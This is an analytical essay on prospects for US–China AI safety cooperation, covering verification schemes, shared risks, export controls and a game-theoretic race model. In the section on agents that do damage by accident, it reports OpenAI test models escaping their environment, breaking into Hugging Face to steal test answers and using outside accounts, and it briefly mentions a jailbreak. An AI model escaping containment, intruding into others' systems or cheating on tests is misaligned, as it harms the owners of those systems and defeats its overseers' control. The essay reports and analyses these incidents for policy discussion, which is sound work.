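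*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. It examines 24 technologies with both military and civilian uses, comparing how easily an observer could tell the uses apart and how widely each had spread through the armed forces and the economy. Agreements almost never emerged where the uses looked alike and the technology was widespread, a combination the paper calls the "dead zone".

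In the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. Nuclear technology is also hard to sort into civilian and military, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, and an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about the rest of a country's military or economy, so states could tolerate inspections.

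Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can also help plan them for an army, and nobody can tell which it is doing by looking at the data centre where it runs. A single data centre may serve a bank, a hospital and a defence ministry.

A compute cap avoids part of this difficulty. It would apply to civilian and military training alike, so an inspector would only have to distinguish very large runs from everything else. Kimpson's experiment suggests that this may be feasible for ordinary training. However, the cap would restrict valuable civilian work, which states usually want to protect, and it would not protect other secrets kept in the same building.

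### Checking without looking

Several proposed methods are meant to prove compliance while revealing almost nothing else. Harack and colleagues describe one that uses *cryptographic commitments*. A commitment is a short string of characters computed from a file. It does not reveal the file's contents, but anyone who later receives the file can use it to confirm that nobody has changed the file.

Suppose China were checking an American company. The company's data centre would produce commitments for the code, data and weights it used. The company would later send the actual files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre jointly built and guarded by both governments. Machines there would check that the files matched the commitments and run China's tests, which could also stay secret. China would receive only the results, perhaps just a yes or no.

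If this worked, it would answer Coe and Vaynman, because China could become more confident without learning anything it could exploit. It would also weaken the dead zone prediction, which assumes that a state must reveal the inner workings of its AI to prove what the AI does.

But the plan moves the need for trust to the neutral data centre, which would receive both countries' most valuable AI secrets. Each government would suspect the other of tampering with the centre's chips, software or locks. Inspectors would still have to examine the company's own site to check that the commitments covered everything running there. Harack and colleagues think that devices outside the chips might be designed and installed in a few months of focused work, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much a full system would cost or how difficult it would be. This kind of arrangement also cannot test files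 from a data centre that its owner never declared.

Military sites are the hardest case because even their location may be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to an undisclosed location. They also advise governments not to put AI chips beside other sensitive equipment. Following this advice is much cheaper now than it will be later, and either government can do so without waiting for the other.

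The same conflict exists on a smaller scale inside the United States. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic gives METR staff access much like an employee's and cannot veto their reports, but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that the company can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. The companies chose these assessors. An inspector sent by Beijing would need at least as much access, and would report to the government that the companies most fear will steal their models.

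## Which AI risks do the two countries share?

A government would give a rival's inspectors this much access only if it feared something worse than espionage. Officials and scholars in both countries describe such dangers, and their lists overlap. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), a security scholar at Tsinghua University, borrows three classes of risk from the *International AI Safety Report*: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks such as job losses. Xiao thinks misuse is the most promising place to start and that systemic risks may be the least politically sensitive.

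The case for talks is strongest where AI could cause harm across borders that neither country can prevent alone. It weakens if a government also wants the dangerous ability for itself. Some problems occur in both countries without being shared. If a chatbot harms a child in Ohio, for example, nobody in Shanghai is worse off, and each government can regulate chatbots without asking the other.

| Risk | Who would be harmed | Could one country prevent it alone? | Does either government want the ability? |
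|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists with AI-designed germs | both countries, if the disease spreads | no | both have renounced biological weapons |
| Terrorists with chemical weapons | mainly the place they attack | no | both have renounced chemical weapons |
| Criminals who hack with AI | anyone who uses the flawed software | no | yes, both |
| AI agents that escape from tests | whoever owns the systems they enter | only the developer's country | both want capable agents, but not escapes |
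| Loss of human control | possibly everyone | no | no, but both want more powerful AI |
| AI that decides on a nuclear launch | both countries, and others | only on its own side | neither says so |
| AI in other military decisions | soldiers and civilians on both sides | only on its own side | yes, both |

### Germs and chemicals

The two countries' interests coincide most closely on biological weapons. A contagious germ released in one country could soon reach the other, and its makers could have used an American or a Chinese AI model. A chemical attack does not spread in the same way, so the shared interest is weaker, though each country could still be the target of an attack planned with the other's model. Both governments have joined the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, although American officials have questioned whether China fully complies with the biological weapons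 treaty.

The two governments describe this danger in similar words. Bessent wants to keep powerful models from non-state actors. According to Xiao, the chair's statement at China's main AI conference in July called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks. Tech Policy Press reports that unofficial "Track II" talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua, which began in 2019, led this year to a Brookings report on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors.

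Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed Chinese institute, has also developed its own evaluations for extreme AI risks, according to Singer (2026) in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. If he is right, negotiators can spend less time arguing about whether the dangers exist. The results don't show what Beijing would give up to reduce those dangers, since the lab does not make policy.

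Singer advises the two countries to compare testing practices but not the specialised biological knowledge that goes into some models, because sharing it could increase the risk. A tester who explains exactly which dangerous question a model answered may give away part of the answer. The governments could exchange test designs and general results, but they would often have to withhold the details the other side would need to check them.

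### Hacking, a danger that both governments use

Criminals who hack banks or power companies threaten both countries, which run much of the same software. But both governments also hack. When one finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can either report the flaw, which makes everyone safer, including its rival, or keep it secret and use it to spy.

China requires companies and researchers to report the software flaws they find to the government, and its Ministry of State Security uses some of them for espionage, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022). The commission advises the US Congress and is generally critical of China. The American government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use. In 2017 a hacking tool built by the National Security Agency leaked. The US government says North Korean hackers used it in the WannaCry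 attack, which locked computers in British hospitals and also hit Chinese universities and petrol stations.

Late in 2025 Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its AI to try to break into roughly 30 companies and government agencies, as IEEE ComSoc's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing aims to reshape IT cybersecurity* recounts. Better models could make secret software flaws less valuable, because one country's model may soon find the same flaws as the other's. They could also make it easier to stockpile flaws. A government that expects its rival to stockpile them has a reason to do the same, even if both countries would be safer with the flaws repaired.

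### Claude Mythos and the institutions left out

This conflict became much more concrete on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to release publicly. Instead, as its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes, it gave Mythos to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models.

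By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Japanese and South Korean institutions got access.

ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* quotes China-based analysts at IDC, a market research company, who wrote that Chinese security vendors were "completely excluded" from Glasswing. The analysts pointed out that Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws. They argued that these institutions would have to find and repair the flaws on their own, and so would stay exposed for longer.

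The analysts are partly right, because when the maintainers of an open-source program publish a fix, a Chinese bank can install it like anyone else. But Glasswing's partners can learn of some flaws earlier, and Chinese companies cannot use Mythos to search their own software for flaws. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone slow to install it.

At a Track II meeting in Singapore in April, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, relaying a New York Times report, says that the exchange alarmed the White House National Security Council and that American officials believed Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Their alarm is understandable, since a model that can repair a Chinese bank's software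 can also look for ways to break into an American bank's. Access would have been complicated for China too, because a Chinese bank would have had to let an American model read its code. Xiao notes that China's national database of software flaws later reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, after which Alibaba banned the model internally.

Chinese officials privately fear that the United States could turn Anthropic's Mythos model into an offensive weapon, according to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026). Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said China needed its own, according to *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* (OODA Loop). His company launched a model in June that it presented as an alternative, according to *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like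 models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* (Constantin, 2026). The export ban was a short-lived US order against foreign use, including by allies, of Mythos and a related model, Fable.

Fear of Mythos has produced two kinds of response in China. *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks* (Murdoch and Ngui, 2026) reported that Hong Kong's banking regulator had prepared a new framework for testing how well banks could respond to and recover from attacks. That makes Hong Kong's banks safer without making anyone else less safe. The other response, a Chinese Mythos, would also help Chinese defenders, but American officials would see it as a new weapon, just as Chinese officials see Mythos.

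Keeping such a model closed only delays the risk. Anthropic said in June that it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has made the clearest attempt by a Chinese company to limit this danger in an open-weight model. Before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept general programming tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want an open release to push AI's hacking ability beyond that of existing models.

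Moonshot also tested the effect of the removal by giving the model recently disclosed flaws in real software and asking it to turn them into working attacks, with three attempts at each. A version trained without the removal succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version succeeded on 81.0% (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

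Removing the security material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the 57.5 points that the new model would otherwise have gained over the old one. Maier notes that nobody set out to train Kimi to hack and that it gained the ability through broad training in programming. Much of that ability evidently remains without the security material, and Moonshot might have to make the model worse at programming to remove the rest.

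The 81% does not predict how the model would do against every target. Kimi K3 scored 33% on Moonshot's test, where the tasks came with the program's source code and a hint, but it produced none of the most serious attacks in the British and American test on the Chrome browser's code engine.

The choice of safeguard is especially important for open-weight models, because anyone with enough hardware can download one and train out its refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards were weak even without such tampering, and CAISI and its British counterpart found that they did not stop the model from attempting attacks. Leaving material out of the training data should give longer-lasting protection, because a user cannot unlock knowledge that the model never acquired. However, someone with suitable data could still teach the model some of what Moonshot left out.

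Moonshot's rule also depends on what other companies have already released. Moonshot justifies releasing K3.1 Pro by saying that the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. As American models get better at hacking, the rule would let Moonshot release models that are better at it too. The argument makes sense if defenders have used those months to repair their software, but Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

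The removal is stronger evidence of Chinese concern than a speech would be, because Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability and published the figures. But its motives may have been mixed. A week earlier, Beijing had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malicious software, and over the summer Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Moonshot would have had reason to look careful even if it didn't fear hackers.

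### Agents that do damage by accident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had been testing how well the models could hack and had reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI (2026) says that the models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, where they took the answers to the test from a database. They also used four accounts on other online services. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI thinks they were trying to cheat on the test.

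One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule requiring safety checks only before release would not have covered it. The day before, OpenAI had described another unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

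Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it had no control over OpenAI's tests. Only OpenAI, or the government with authority over it, could have stopped the models at the source. The United States and China likewise can't control each other's companies, so each benefits when the other's companies contain their agents well. Neither government wants an escape, but both want agents with the skills that made these escapes harmful, and someone has to test those skills.

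Hugging Face and OpenAI investigated the break-in together. If Chinese investigators had instead found an American AI agent in a hospital database and heard nothing from Washington for weeks, they might well have concluded that it was spying. Xiao warns that under such distrust a technical failure could look like deliberate hostility and lead to retaliation. The incident channel is supposed to reduce that danger. Hugging Face also needed help from across the US–China divide, as the open model it used in its defence came from Z.ai in China.

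### Losing human control

An AI system that nobody could correct or switch off might harm both countries, whichever one built it. Neither could prevent this by restraining only its own companies. In theory, this makes loss of control the most fully shared risk, but people disagree strongly about how likely it is. *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that analysts agreed out-of-control AI would in theory threaten both powers, but differed on the odds. This disagreement matters because a government that thinks the chance is tiny will not give up much to reduce it.

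Xi has called for human control of AI, and other Chinese figures have also spoken about its risks. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China. In the United States, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to make room for keeping AI under human control.

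The two governments could sign a statement about human control of AI and still expect different things from it, because they may mean different things by the same words. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now studies AI policy, points out that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, the phrase can mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology and security from foreign threats. A model that ran on Chinese chips and obeyed Chinese regulators might count as controllable in the second sense even if it sometimes deceived its developers.

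### Nuclear and military decisions

In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. An automatic response could have killed people in many countries without benefiting either side. The US and Chinese governments can each keep people in charge of their own weapons, but neither can protect itself from an error in the other's automated systems.

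This shared interest is narrow. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while both armed forces want AI for much of what leads up to that decision and for conventional war. An officer could be fully in charge and still make a terrible decision by relying on a faulty AI warning. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests that the two governments build on the Lima statement with an official dialogue on military AI. Sandia is an American nuclear weapons laboratory, so the suggestion does not come from opponents of these weapons. But each side would have more to lose by agreeing as the dialogue moved from launch decisions to drones or targeting.

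### What people who have negotiated expect

Kimmel asked two groups of experts which of these subjects the governments could usefully discuss. One group was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and the other was six people who work on AI safety in Track II talks. They rated twelve possible topics from one to five for feasibility, meaning the chance that government talks would make real progress, and for value, meaning the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel published the ratings shortly before the September summit.

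Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable but differed on whether it would work. The former officials put only two topics above 50% for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics more urgent.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

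- the risk that current or coming models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- a renewed discussion of nuclear risk

Kimmel recommends starting with the first three, because experts can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests generally align. This recommendation fits the case for starting with terrorism, but the former officials' ratings support it less well. Of the four leading topics, the former officials thought talks were more likely than not to succeed only on nuclear risk. The other three must rank highly because of their ratings for value, the Track II group's optimism, or both.

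The former officials thought repairing open-source software was feasible, but it did not reach the combined top four. Repairs would address part of China's complaint about Glasswing, since both countries depend on the same programs. Kimmel thinks a statement of principles might help, but that the work itself would require close cooperation. Each government would also have to report flaws that its spies might prefer to keep secret.

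The survey is too small to rank the topics reliably. If one of the seven former officials had changed a rating from two to five, the group's average would have moved by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, easily enough to change a borderline topic's position. Kimmel found the former officials through professional contacts and the others through contacts and referrals, so people with similar views may be overrepresented. The gap between the two groups is more believable than any single ranking, because it appeared on nearly every topic and former negotiators have seen many talks fail. But all the former officials were American, and their Chinese counterparts might have picked two different topics.

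## Why has shared risk not led to shared restraint?

Two governments can fear the same disaster and still both act in ways that make it more likely. A small model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how.

Each country either restrains its AI development or races. Each country that races adds Δ to the chance of a disaster, which would do harm H to each of the two countries. A country that races alone also gains a lead worth L, and its rival loses L. If both race, neither gains a lead.

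Let H be 1,000, L be 50 and Δ be 2%. Each country that races then adds an expected loss of 20 to both countries. If China holds back, the United States gets 30 by racing (50 − 20) and 0 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets −40 by racing and −70 by holding back, because it bears the risk that China creates and also loses the lead. Racing is therefore the better choice for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets −40, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever L > ΔH, because each country weighs the whole lead against only the part of the added danger that falls on itself.

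When the added risk, Δ, is 6%, each racer adds a loss of 60, which is more than the lead is worth, so both countries restrain without any agreement. The switch from racing to restraint comes at 5%. Two governments can therefore accept the same list of dangers and still act differently, because one puts the added risk at 2% and the other at 6%. The worried country would restrain while its rival raced. By its own estimate, it would get −110, which is terrible but slightly better than the −120 it would expect if it raced too.

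The model also suggests why a rival's warnings are hard to believe. At 2%, a country that races gets 30 if its rival holds back and −40 if its rival also races, so persuading the rival to hold back is worth 70. Each side therefore has a motive to exaggerate the danger, which gives the other a reason to discount even an honest warning.

Now suppose the two countries agree to restraint, and each has a probability q of catching the other if it cheats. A country that catches the other cheating starts racing too, which is a believable threat because racing gives it −40 instead of −70. Cheating then yields 30 if it goes unnoticed and −40 if it is caught, for an average of 30 − 70q. This is positive only when q is below 3/7, or about 43%.

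| Risk added by each racer (Δ) | Result of racing alone | Result for each if both race | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | −20 | 67% |
| 2% | 30 | −40 | 43% |
| 4% | 10 | −80 | 11% |
| 6% | −10 | −120 | none |

The less a government fears AI, the better inspections must be to deter it from cheating, and its rival may refuse to allow inspections that good. If detection is slow, the chance of catching a cheat must be higher still. For a government that puts the risk from AI at 2%, that chance must be above two thirds if the government would keep half its lead after being caught.

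### What the model leaves out

Companies train most frontier models, and their incentives differ from their governments'. A company collects much of the profit from a lead but would suffer only a small share of the harm from a disaster, so it may race when its government would prefer restraint. American companies also compete with each other, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. If the US and China both paused, a third country could use the time to catch up.

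*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among several teams in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. The danger could increase with more teams, greater enmity between them and, less obviously, more knowledge of each other's abilities, since a team that knows it is only just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. This last finding is a reason for the US and China to compare testing methods before they compare scores.

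Restraint is easier when countries face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the US and China choose every year whether to race, can see each other's choices, and respond to any cheating by racing in every later year. At 2%, a country that cheats gains 30 once and loses 40 in each later year, so restraint can last if the chance of facing the choice again is above 3/7. But they may not face it again. Asia Times quotes Trump saying in July that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win", and a president who expects one decisive victory has little reason to worry about retaliation the next year.

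Restraint is also all or nothing in the model, but in practice some precautions barely slow a racer down. A laboratory that protects its AI model's weights from theft makes terrorism less likely and keeps its lead. Such measures should be the easiest for governments to adopt, with or without a deal.

Finally, the model assumes that each country knows what the other wants. Robert Jervis's classic international relations paper, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), drops that assumption. A state that only wants to be safe may arm itself, its neighbour may mistake this for preparation to attack and arm in turn, and both end up less safe. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Claude Mythos comes close to that case because it can find a flaw for someone who wants to fix it or for someone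 who wants to exploit it.

### A year of talks and controls

Neither government has acted as if the danger of AI outweighed the benefit of leading in it. The Trump administration flatly rejected American companies' calls to slow AI development, citing the race with China (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). The Chinese Foreign Ministry also pushed back against those calls in September and warned against "fear-mongering". Later that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Both governments look like players in one of the table's upper rows, but we can't tell from their behaviour whether they think the danger is small or the prize enormous.

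Meanwhile they were competing over chips and access to models, often in the same weeks as the talks.

| 2026 | Talks | Chips and access to models |
|---|---|---|
| January | none | Washington agrees to consider H200 sales to China case by case |
| May | presidents agree to a dialogue | reports of H200 approvals, then guidance on Chinese companies abroad |
| June | none known | Washington cuts off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
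| July | news of talks planned for September | American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models |
| September | New York session and Washington summit | American negotiators keep chip controls out of the talks |
| November | Shenzhen meeting | the rule on remote access to chips takes effect the same day |

The export controls began before the dialogue. Washington has kept ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019, and in October 2022 it banned sales of Nvidia's best AI chips there. Washington has since expanded the controls intermittently to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

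### The H200: for sale, with conditions

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, loosened its policy on licensing chips like the H200 for China. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse these licenses. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review.

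The conditions are strict. The text in the Federal Register limits a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent anyone on a blacklist from using the chips remotely. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) adds that the US government takes a share of the revenue and that the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry more about tampering and backdoors.

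During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 H200s each. At 40% of peak speed, 75,000 H200s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 39 days. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none. Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" buy because they wanted to develop their own chips. Fudan University replies that this explanation risks mistaking effect for cause, because it ignores the American conditions on the sales. Both explanations could be true, since a government that wants its own chip industry has one more reason to turn down terms it finds humiliating.

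In this episode, Washington offered a fairly good chip and Beijing hesitated, which complicates the usual story that China wants chips above all and Washington refuses to sell them. In return for the chip, Washington asked for money and a chance to test the chips, but not for any promise about AI safety.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip can rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia. On May 31, twelve days after China announced the dialogue, BIS issued guidance about Chinese companies overseas. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company takes delivery. That requirement dates from 2023, and it does not stop a Malaysian or American company from owning the chips and renting them to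 a Chinese customer.

A rule that took effect on November 19 requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or countries under American arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 16,000, so about 750 H200s reach the threshold. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting one large cluster among several buildings.

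This threshold is far below the scale of frontier training. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H200s would need about five months to supply the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that DeepSeek used for R1, a model from early 2025. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

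Most awkwardly for the talks, the rule came from the Treasury, which Bessent heads, and the National Security Council, according to BIS's press release (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Five days before BIS released the rule, Bessent told a New York audience that the dialogue would help prevent misunderstanding between the two countries' systems. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

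The timing may have been accidental, since Morrison Foerster also mentions that people expected Congress to intensely scrutinize the diversion of chips to China. A Chinese negotiator would still be hard to persuade that the American safety and chip teams were separate.

### The order on Fable and Mythos

In June, Washington used an export control for what looks like a safety purpose. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on June 12 the company received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

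The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way to get round a model's safeguards, that let Fable look for software flaws. The company replied that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a clear procedure. Officials lifted the order within three weeks. According to the German broadcaster DW, they did so after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and deal with security risks.

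The order shut out Britons and Japanese as well as Chinese, so it did not single out China. But restricting access by nationality was a strange response to a faulty safeguard, because an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. A Chinese observer could not tell from the order whether Washington was containing a dangerous model or keeping a useful one for Americans, so Jervis's problem of telling defence from offence applies to rules as well as to weapons.

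### Distillation

The quarrel over distillation began before the May summit, when the White House science office accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models by training on their outputs. The accusation came in a memorandum. On July 21, Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese companies had built models on American ones, according to Asia Times. Reuters reported the same day that he would lead the September talks.

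By the next day the charge had become specific. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the chip claim, and outsiders have no way to determine whether either charge is true.

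Distillation can weaken the incentive to race. If a follower can copy a leader's progress in a few months, a lead is worth less, and in the model a smaller L (the value of a lead) makes restraint more attractive. Washington would rather stop the copying, which would make a lead worth more.

The dispute also makes technical cooperation harder. An American tester who shows Chinese colleagues how a model solves a dangerous task may be handing over training material. The dispute also mixes a commercial complaint with a safety problem that might interest both governments. If a company copies a closed model's abilities into an open-weight one, nobody can withdraw them. Beijing has reason to care, because criminals in China can download the open-weight model too. But American officials have publicly accused a leading Chinese company of theft, which makes it hard to ask Beijing for help.

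### Chips for safety

In one possible bargain, called *chips for safety*, the United States would relax controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger AI safety measures in return. Singer writes that Washington rejected such a deal in 2024 and should reject it again. Brookings would exclude export controls from the talks, along with policy on open models and Chinese access to American models.

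The deal is risky for the United States because China could count the chips as they arrived, but the United States could not yet verify China's promise of restraint. In the model, suppose that Washington offered chips worth just over 30 to China, enough to outweigh what China could gain by cheating, and that giving them up lowered the US payoff by the same amount. If both countries then showed restraint, the United States would end up with about −30, better than the −40 it gets from a race. But if it sent the chips first and China raced anyway, the United States would race too and end up with about −70. It could send the chips in instalments, but it would have to check Chinese compliance before each one.

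Washington has other reasons to refuse. The chips could help China's armed forces as well as its companies. And if Beijing already wants to keep AI away from terrorists for its own sake, it might do so without any concession from Washington.

Sebastian Mallaby, a writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the United States should consider relaxing its chip export controls in exchange for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* quotes him calling the controls "an act of aggression" and arguing that Washington should be willing to compromise on them because they did not prevent China from building powerful AI. There is also a case for trading early, because a concession on American chips will be worth less to Beijing as Chinese chips take a larger share of the market. Chinese chips made up more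 than 41% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University. Washington has also weakened its position by opening the way for H200s in January without asking for any safety commitment, and it cannot easily get one now for the same concession. Even so, the trade looks premature while neither government can check the other's promises.

### Does a lead make safe talks possible?

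Bessent told CNBC in May that he doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China were the one this far ahead. The same month, Anthropic argued in a policy memo that a lead gives companies and governments more time. If Chinese models catch up, it said, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less, and both governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competitors, but its argument is consistent with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding about close races.

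Chris McGuire, who ran AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, thinks a lead in AI also gives the US leverage. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that China is about eight months behind and believes it can catch up, so it treats safety talks as a way to get chips. He would close every loophole in the export controls and widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He argues that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep its own commitments because the US might use its superior models to detect cheating.

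This plan explains why China would want limits on American AI but not why the United States would accept any. A country two years ahead would have more to lose by slowing down. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Domino Theory, objects that publicly blaming Chinese progress on loopholes and theft will make technical safety talks harder.

The nuclear record only partly supports McGuire. The United States and the Soviet Union reached modest agreements while the United States had a large lead, but limits on their main weapons came when the two were closer to equal. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and offered to put them under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the terms and tested its own bomb three years later. McGuire cites the hotline between Washington and Moscow and the partial test ban, both from 1963. They were agreed while the United States had far more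 warheads, but McGuire attributes them to fear after the Cuban missile crisis. The first agreement to cap the two countries' missile launchers came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

### Is safety a cover for containment?

Chen Xia, a Shandong-based columnist quoted by Asia Times, predicted in July that the September talks would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" and that Washington would concede nothing on technology. Chen thinks the United States wants global AI rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, wrote that Washington no longer expects to eliminate China as a competitor and is trying to make its advantage last as long as possible. Fudan University takes a milder view, saying that the United States negotiates from strength and hopes to spread its values through AI rules, but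 that the two countries share a real interest in stopping terrorists and criminals.

Much of this is a fair description of the chip controls. American officials say openly that they want to stay ahead of China. After the May summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the best technology to a country that could copy it and overtake America. McGuire explicitly pairs a safety dialogue with a campaign to widen America's lead.

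The idea that safety is a pretext for holding China back fits the talks less well. A government using that pretext would presumably press China to accept safety rules, but Trump has opposed global rules, and his administration has rejected a slowdown at home. BIS justifies the November rule by national security and American leadership, without mentioning AI safety. Washington has been open about limiting China's access to chips, while the calls for restraint have come mainly from American companies and researchers whom the administration overruled. Beijing may find it hard to tell the administration apart from these companies and researchers, especially when Anthropic asks for both safety cooperation and tighter controls.

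### Can chips stay out of the talks?

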